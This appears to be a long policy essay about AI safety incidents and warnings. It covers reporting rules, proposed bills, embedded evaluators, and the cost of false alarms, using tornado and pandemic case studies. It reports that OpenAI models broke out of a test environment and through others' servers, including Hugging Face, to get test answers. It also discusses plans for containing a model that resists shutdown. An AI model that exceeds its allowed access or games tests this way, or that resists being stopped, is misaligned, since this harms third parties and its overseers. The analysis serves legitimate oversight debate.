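Reporting is a sensible problem to work on. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. These state laws are binding, but all three define an incident so narrowly that none of the breakouts has clearly qualified. In the European Union, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion insufficient and opened an investigation, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report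 the intrusion.

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November task force meeting about how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI attacks without fear of legal trouble. The task force later urged federal agencies to give companies that report in good faith at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). This could produce useful information, because a bank that expects a fine has a reason not to report an attack, but the proposal places no requirements on the companies that build the models.

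The demand for faster disclosure may have more force than its legal status suggests. Ferguson's commission was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers remember what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. But a company that complies out of fear cannot know what will satisfy officials, who can stop asking whenever they lose interest. It is also unclear who would check the companies' claims. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

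The most concrete step came on December 3, when the leaders of the task force and the AI companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, though Trump calls it "morally binding". But companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and anyone will be able to see whether they have. It will matter more whether the auditors can inspect models before release and publish what they find. The task force's own 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If it has produced only a report by then, it would be fair to call it cosmetic, but it would be premature to do so now.

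### Two bills

The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They drew it from a broader AI bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026) rather than writing it in those two days. It would require developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with stricter duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

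The bill would also require reports on the risks of models that companies use internally, according to a first assessment thezvi wrote before studying the whole text. This requirement could have made OpenAI examine its test environment before July. The government could also shut models down in an emergency. But thezvi found no requirement to bring the risk of catastrophe below any particular level, so a developer could describe a serious danger accurately, pass its audit and carry on.

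His larger worry was that only a new under secretary of commerce could enforce the law, while states would permanently lose the power to pass their own. If that official had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for only three years, and that a safety group still thought it did too little. A weak federal law can be a good start if states can improve on it, as California did with car exhaust. With permanent preemption, an unenforced FRONTIER Act could leave Americans with less protection than state laws now give them, which would make it counterproductive rather than merely cosmetic. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November.

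Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a license, so a developer might be able to choose a lenient evaluator. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws.

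Officials could hardly have met that standard before the July intrusion, because OpenAI was only testing its models and the harm they did was far short of a catastrophe. Involving a court still has some value, since a judge could prevent hasty decisions like the June order against Fable and Mythos. A lower standard of proof, or a short emergency order that a court reviews afterward, would keep that protection without making officials wait until a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, so the final version may be better than the leaked one.

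### What the companies changed

Companies can act faster than Congress, and some did. OpenAI said it had rewritten its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion, with stronger monitoring and security, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they had slowed development over safety concerns, then resumed work once they had new safeguards. Slowing down was not only for show, because a delay costs a frontier developer money and may shrink its lead.

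Better monitoring addresses a real cause of the intrusion, but it is not enough, because OpenAI's staff had let the test continue despite an alert in June. The new rules would make a difference if an alert now stops a test automatically, or if someone outside the team running the test decides whether it continues. OpenAI has published few details that would help outsiders check whether either is true. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the intrusion, but a single investigation cannot show whether staff will follow the new rules next year. A company can also change its own rules again. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but by at most $1 million per violation.

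SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices at frontier developers. The report found that few of the top companies had published plans for shutting down a model that resisted their attempts to stop it. Some companies may have plans that they keep private, since publishing the details could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around them. They could still show these plans to an outside evaluator.

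Clarke's work suggests that publishing a plan would not prove much either. A company can rehearse containing today's models by letting one loose in a realistic but sealed copy of its network and measuring how long staff take to find every running copy of the model, cancel its passwords and cut its access to computing power. Nobody has relevant experience with a system much more capable than its operators, so a confident plan for containing one would probably be a fantasy document. In a more honest plan, the company would state the level of ability beyond which it does not know how to contain a model, and commit not to train models beyond that level.

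The strongest change is that outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says that six METR staff members have been given access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November and covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

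These arrangements pose a real risk to the company, because a critical report could embarrass it or give a regulator evidence. They also give outsiders a chance to notice problems the company would rather not mention. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have asked why staff had ignored the alert.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but the comparison overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner's agency can legally order a bank to change its practices, whereas AI evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they evaluate. Even legal authority does not guarantee that examiners will notice serious problems. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase when its London traders lost some $6 billion on bets that the bank had repeatedly played down. The evaluators' first critical reports, and how much Anthropic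 and OpenAI remove from them, will be better evidence of whether these arrangements are only for show than the announcements are.

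## What does a false alarm cost the people who raised it?

If an evaluator at an AI company reports a danger that never materializes, the company, the press and politicians may give less weight to the next report, even if the first one was reasonable. This cry-wolf effect would make the first warning counterproductive if it led people to ignore a later alarm about a real catastrophe. Fear of the effect could also keep people from warning anyone at all.

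### Four kinds of false alarm

Some false alarms are reasonable warnings about something unlikely. A doctor who orders a scan because a patient has a 5% chance of cancer has not made a mistake if the scan is clear. Health officials who prepared for swine flu in 1976 and 2009 could make a similar defense. Others are exaggerations, in which someone calls a disaster certain or imminent without good evidence. People can also blame AI for a real event that it did not cause, such as a blackout that began with a fallen tree. And sometimes a warning looks like a false alarm because people heeded it and prevented the disaster.

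People who exaggerate or blame AI carelessly deserve less trust. A reasonable warning that doesn't come true should only slightly reduce trust in the person who gave it, and a warning that prevented a disaster should increase that trust somewhat. But outsiders often can't tell these cases apart.

The year 2000 computer bug is the best-known example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so programmers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, by a common estimate. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that consultants had invented the crisis. They pointed out that Italy and other countries that had done much less also had few problems. Programmers replied that they had fixed many real faults, and that the countries that started late depended less on computers and benefited from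 repairs software makers had already made. Some of the faults they missed did cause harm, including one that led a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down syndrome. The repairs probably prevented serious trouble in some industries and wasted money in others, but nobody can say how much of each.

### The arithmetic of warning and trust

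Suppose a town hears 50 alarms, each with a 2% chance of being right. Precautions cost $1 million per alarm and always work, and the disaster would cost $100 million. Taking precautions every time costs $50 million, while never taking them costs $100 million on average (50 × 0.02 × $100 million). The town does better to heed every alarm, even though on average 49 of the 50 will be false. If the precautions also hide any sign that the disaster was coming, the town will think all 50 were false.

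An alarm is generally worth heeding if its chance of being right is greater than the cost of precautions divided by the cost of the disaster. Here, that ratio is 1%.

How much should each miss reduce people's trust? Suppose the town considers it equally likely that a warner is never right and that the warner is right a fraction q of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, its belief in the useful warner after n misses should be

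(1 − q)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − q)ⁿ).

| Misses in a row | Belief in a warner who is right 10% of the time | Belief in a warner who is right 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 45% |
| 21 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 27% |

Ten misses in a row should do little damage to the credibility of someone who warns of very unlikely disasters. A good warner whose alarms are right about 2% of the time has an 82% chance of such a streak, compared with 35% for one expected to be right 10% of the time.

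Trust can fall a long way before it makes sense to stop listening. After ten misses, the next alarm from the 10% warner still has a 2.6% chance of being right, well above the 1% at which precautions are worthwhile. The town should keep responding until it has seen 21 misses. Trust in the 2% warner falls more slowly, but even the first alarm has just a 1% chance of being right, because the town only half believes in this warner to begin with. A single miss makes the next alarm not worth heeding. People who warn of rare disasters therefore need some other way to earn trust, such as evidence that others can check.

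A single correct alarm would show that a person's warnings have some value. But people who predict human extinction can't earn trust that way, because no one would be alive to see that they were right. The nearest substitute is a warning shot, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which confirmed part of what people worried about loss of control had predicted.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, has used a similar calculation to defend people who cry wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She thinks treating a single false alarm as a disgrace frightens people out of mentioning real risks. She would rather collect people's predictions and score them over time.

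One of her readers objected that the shepherd and the neighbors have different amounts to lose. Losing the flock may be a hundred times worse than a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times worse for neighbors who have to get out of bed to save someone else's sheep. If each alarm has a 2% chance of being right, the shepherd should keep shouting and the neighbors should stay in bed. AI companies are in much the same position as the neighbors. A company that delays a model takes the loss itself, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so it may dismiss a warning that the public would be wise to heed.

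### Why people keep quiet

Lucius Caviola, Matt Coleman, Christoph Winter and Joshua Lewis ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether people withhold warnings to protect their reputations. In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a new virus that would kill millions. They could warn the public and recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. People who had to give their names rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who could stay anonymous rated it at 5.25.

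Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but participants were more afraid of being blamed for warning about the unlikely storm. They were also more willing to pay a quarter of a month's income to warn about it anonymously.

The same pattern appeared among people who might have to give such warnings. In a survey about threats to their town's revenue, 498 elected local officials in the United States had a stronger preference for anonymity when the loss was large but unlikely. In a study of 500 AI researchers, participants worried more about being criticized for warning of a severe but unlikely AI risk than for warning of a milder but likely one, even though the study described both as equally important to prepare for.

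This fear has some basis. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justified if the harm had not occurred, even though the warner could not have known the outcome in advance. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

All of these situations were imaginary, and the differences were modest. Even the participants who had to give their names were slightly more willing than unwilling to warn. The studies show that warning about an unlikely disaster feels risky, but they don't show how often people who give such warnings in real life lose a job, a grant or an audience.

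The findings also suggest some remedies. People blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said how unlikely the harm was. They were more willing to speak up when they had objective evidence or when others had already spoken. Caviola and his colleagues suggest routinely asking experts to list the risks they see, so that nobody has to volunteer an alarm. They also suggest publishing anonymous warnings with a description of the expert's qualifications. In AI, few people work on the most capable models, so a description precise enough to be convincing might identify the expert.

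### What happens after many false tornado warnings?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so forecasters have had many chances to lose the public's trust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They allowed for differences such as tornado strength and how early the warnings came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by issuing warnings more readily.

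Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but could not see what people did when they heard a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe storms and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Their estimates imply that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

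But most of these people did not know that false alarms were common. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People may learn from false alarms without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way that the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues advised caution about their result.

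*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relieved and grateful, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning.

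These surveys may have missed a real effect, because nearly everyone in them had experienced many false alarms. The average false alarm ratio was almost 90%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where no tornado had followed any recent warning. Participants may also have remembered being more careful than they were. The tornado studies suggest that false alarms sometimes make people less careful, but not that people stop listening to warnings altogether.

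Forecasters can also lose trust by failing to warn. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Ripberger and others found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The public also seems to distinguish honest mistakes from careless ones. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a prediction that had not come true, often adding that the forecasters had good reason to make it. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

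People may lose trust in AI warnings faster than in tornado warnings. Heeding a tornado warning usually means spending less than an hour in a basement, and tornadoes strike every year, so people can see why they should heed the warnings. Someone who wants to pause frontier AI development is asking for a much larger sacrifice to prevent something that has never happened.

### Giving the odds

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested false alarms in a controlled experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. In the setup, as described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 354 students decided before each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students received advice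 from a computer, which was a false alarm 64% of the time for one group and 68% for another. The group with more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less money, though the effect was moderate.

Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling the students the chance of a freeze worked better, because they could then see that a warning had been reasonable even if the temperature stayed above freezing.

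*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, also found that people acted more often when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations. A flat recommendation sounds certain, which makes a false alarm more damaging. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of both. But probabilities don't remove the problem. *Weathering Climate Change*, an experiment with farmers, used probabilistic forecasts, and farmers who experienced false alarms still made worse decisions in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

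Some AI safety campaigners think that hedged language will never produce urgent political action, and that overconfidence damages their credibility only among technical experts. These experiments suggest that campaigners can admit uncertainty and still press for urgent action, for example by saying that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and demanding a particular law. But the students were trying to earn money by making good decisions, so they had more reason than voters do to think carefully about a probability.

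### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or impersonate others. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

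OpenAI had warned about a possibility and called the staged release an experiment, so the press exaggerated more than the company did. The nine-month delay did society very little harm. Machine-written spam and fake news also became common once better models were available, which suggests that the warning was reasonable but early.

People still cite GPT-2 when a company holds back a model. Even so, banks, software makers and the American government took Claude Mythos Preview seriously in April 2026, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped create GPT-2. Anthropic could show software makers the flaws that Mythos had found in their products, while OpenAI in 2019 could only guess how people would use its model. GPT-2 may have reduced trust in the developers somewhat, but evidence that others could check was enough to overcome that.

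### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He also said that some people in the field believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

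Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing was good, because the public had already turned against data centers. He also compares the reaction to the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one,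 so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his claim.

Others attacked the warning or the person who gave it. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) stressed that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and called the panic a distraction from the collapse of public-interest regulators. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted over 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some had no known ties.

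Johnston sympathizes with the people under attack. He searched specifically for hostile posts, so his count shows when the hostility rose but not how many people shared it. He also cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had in the previous year. That polling measures attention, which people can give to a warning without trusting the person who gave it.

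The hostility also began years before anyone could know whether Coxon's warning was false, so it was not a cry-wolf effect. People who warn about AI can evidently face a backlash even when they have gotten nothing wrong.

Suppose that AI has killed nobody by 2036. Someone who had thought a 10% risk and no risk equally likely to be the right estimate should then give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of having been right. If the choice had been between an 80% risk and no risk, the 80% estimate should get only a 17% chance. Hubinger's forecast would therefore lose little credibility if people remembered it as he gave it, but many may instead remember him as having said that AI would kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that researchers use such numbers to express great uncertainty, while most people hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given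 its next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

### Are the warnings marketing?

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's statement for advertising. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this suspicion. In one, companies describe AI as deadly to make it sound powerful. In another, they talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies encourage rules that only they can satisfy, so that smaller competitors have to stop.

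Alexander rejects all three. He cites Grace and others' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon's case also supports Alexander. Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), and someone trying to raise the share price would have had good reason to wait.

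This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still help sell a product. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Investors who hear that AI could destroy humanity may conclude it is worth an enormous amount of money. Developers can also appeal to what Tan called the "saviour premium", the benefit of having responsible people like themselves build it first.

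Seymour also argues that language models have no goals of their own, so people who fear that a model will pursue one are mistaking a pattern in its output for a cause. The Hugging Face intrusion makes this argument less convincing. OpenAI's models kept trying to get the answers to a test by going through someone else's servers, and it made no difference to the victim whether the models had a goal of their own.

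Regulatory capture does not depend on motives either. An executive might sincerely support a licensing law that only three companies can afford to follow, or support a law that makes everyone safer for insincere reasons. A more useful test is who would have to obey a proposed rule and how much it would cost them. Strict duties that apply only to the largest developers, for example, would do little to protect those developers from small competitors.

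The suspicion still gives people a reason to dismiss warnings from the insiders who know most about unreleased models. Independent evaluators who can publish critical reports should be easier to believe, as long as the companies do not pay them or choose what they may examine.

### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After a year of stories about AI models that could hack almost anything, some people suspected an AI attack. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures.

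AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organizations were rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found, and hasty fixes can cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the agency's outage, while Microsoft said AI had not caused the outage at Microsoft.

Anyone who announced an AI attack that week was wrong, and the mistake could make the public slower to believe in a real one. People who said only that an attack was possible and should be investigated had little to apologize for. Headlines can easily omit that distinction, so advocates have good reason to wait for evidence about who or what caused an event, even if they miss the week when public attention is highest.

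### Can a movement survive its failed predictions?

Nobody seems to have measured whether GPT-2, the Coxon affair or the November outages made people trust AI safety advocates less. The polls and counts of hostile posts do not show whether this happened. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask the same people how much they trusted particular advocates before and after a false alarm, and compare their answers with those of people who had not heard about it.

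Past campaigns give some reason to think that advocates can keep their credibility after a false alarm. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1940s, and many people still take them seriously although it has not happened. The climate movement has also survived, even though some activists predicted mass starvation and enormous rises in sea level that have not happened. Supporters of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, predicted disaster when the United States repealed it in 2017. The worst of their predictions did not come true either, and their reputations suffered no obvious harm.

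People still remember these movements, but others may have faded because their predictions failed. Mistakes can also hurt a successful movement. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental rules quoted him for decades afterward. Trust in climate scientists also varies widely between American political parties, so a movement can keep its supporters while losing the trust of much of the rest of the country.

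Nuclear and climate campaigners also kept getting new evidence for their warnings. The Cuban missile crisis and several false alerts showed how a nuclear war could start, and thermometers recorded warming whether or not a particular forecast came true. The break-ins of 2026 similarly gave AI safety advocates evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of today's models, but the break-ins are much weaker evidence that a future model would kill everyone.

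## What do responses to pandemics show?

Public health officials routinely warn about rare disasters, and the same agencies usually handle the next one, so researchers can trace how one alarm affects the response to another. In 1976, American officials prepared for an influenza pandemic that never came. In 2009, one came but was much milder than officials had feared. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and most governments were not ready for it.

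### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Tests showed he had a pig virus similar to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. Thirteen soldiers had become ill with the virus and as many as 500 had caught it, but investigators found no sign that it was spreading between people anywhere else.

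Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year. The government's vaccine advisers met on March 10. They had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished that year's supply. If the companies slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months, as Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall. David Sencer was then the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Within five days, a possibility had turned into a prediction:

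| Date | Source | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most of the advisers, in private | 2–20% |
| March 13 | Sencer's memo to the health secretary | "Strong possibility" |
| March 15 | A deputy, when the secretary asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| March 15 | The secretary's note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |

The advisers had not told each other their estimates, so nobody could question the figures. The secretary also assumed that a pandemic would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Someone who put the chance of a pandemic at 2%, and the chance that it would be that deadly if one came at 2%, should have put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 2,500.

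President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate every American. Manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, so vaccination did not start until October 1. Three elderly people died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were a coincidence. CDC staff had expected some deaths by chance among so many old people, but they had not prepared the press or the public.

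Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in people who had received the vaccine. Vaccinated people seemed to be 11 times as likely to develop it, although their risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. The government stopped the program on December 16. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Apart from one case in Missouri, everyone who caught swine flu that autumn had caught it from pigs.

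Preparing for a pandemic was still reasonable. At the risk officials later measured, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 100 people. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 116,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would on average have prevented more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%. The advisers' lowest estimate was ten times that. By December, after nine months without an outbreak, the chance may well have fallen below 0.2%.

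### Why officials could not change course

Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time. Because of the roosters, officials had to decide in March whether to make it, but they could have waited to decide whether to use it. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Nobody answered him, so when months passed without an outbreak, officials had no agreed point at which to stop.

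Other pressures kept the program going. Several advisers had long wanted to show the value of preventive medicine, and swine flu gave them a chance. One of them described four possible outcomes, depending on whether there was a pandemic and whether there was a program. Only a pandemic without a program counted as a failure of public health. This view left out the harm a needless program could do. Ford had also announced the plan himself, and Sencer and Millar acknowledge that a presidential initiative is harder to change or stop.

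Neustadt and Fineberg would have set a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sencer's staff had rejected waiting because air travelers could spread flu across the country within days, while the vaccine took two weeks to work. State officials who doubted the program told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. That might have been too slow, because in 2009 the main American wave of a new flu peaked about two months after it began. Waiting for a trigger would therefore have led to some deaths if a pandemic had come, but would have avoided the vaccine's harm if none had.

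Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they thought the decision to begin vaccinating deserved serious debate. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modeling study, describes a lasting loss of public confidence. Neustadt and Fineberg found that the affair had shaken officials and doctors, but they thought its effect on the wider public was small and perhaps even positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time.

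The government also learned from the program. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, officials before 1976 had mostly waited for a new virus to appear before planning a response. They now began to plan ahead. They had also used the program's funding to build a much better system for tracking flu and vaccine side effects. That system's detection of the Guillain-Barré cases helped end the program.

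### The milder pandemic of 2009

In April 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on June 11. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses of vaccine. Most people who caught the virus recovered without going to the hospital, and several countries had large amounts of vaccine left over.

Politicians accused WHO of frightening people to benefit drug companies. In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, passed a resolution by 60 votes to one, according to IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). The resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), criticized wasted money, unjustified fear and secrecy about the experts advising WHO. It warned that a loss of confidence in health agencies could be "disastrous"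 in a worse pandemic.

Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 program, led the official review, published as WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). His committee judged the alarm by what officials knew when they raised it. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many were young. Officials had also spent years preparing for a bird flu that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, so they were inclined to expect a deadly pandemic.

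The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions. It also concluded that WHO, which critics had accused of rushing to declare a pandemic, had delayed the declaration until the virus was clearly spreading in several regions. WHO had set up the review, which is a reason for some caution, but the committee could read internal documents and held many of its hearings in public.

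WHO had nevertheless given people reasons for suspicion. One of its web pages said that pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition required only that a disease spread widely. Staff changed the page without explanation, so it looked as if WHO had secretly lowered the standard. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers confidential until August 2010. Five of them, and another expert who advised them, had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO did not consider any of these serious enough to exclude them, but outsiders could not know that.

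The pandemic was also deadlier than many people believed, so although the warning exaggerated the danger, it was not a false alarm. Laboratories had confirmed 18,449 deaths by August 2010, but doctors test only a minority of people who die of flu. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) used death records from 20 countries to estimate that between 123,000 and 203,000 people died in the last nine months of 2009, counting only deaths from respiratory causes. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, whereas ordinary flu mostly kills older people.

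### What the world did with the warning

Fineberg's committee concluded that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic. A treaty, the International Health Regulations, required countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks by 2012. Only 128 of 194 countries answered a survey about their progress, and as few as 10% of those said they were fully ready.

Governments carried out some of the committee's 15 recommendations. In 2011, they agreed on a system for sharing flu viruses and the vaccines that companies make from them. They did not create the $100 million emergency fund the committee wanted until 2015, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,000 people. WHO had waited until August 2014 to declare the epidemic an international emergency, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. Some critics thought the accusations of 2009 had made WHO too cautious,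 but it had other reasons to hesitate, including objections from the affected countries.

Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong disease by relying on a 2011 flu strategy, which assumed that a new virus would spread widely whatever officials did. Ministers therefore had no good plan for stopping a different virus. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, had built large testing and tracing systems after earlier coronavirus outbreaks.

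### COVID-19

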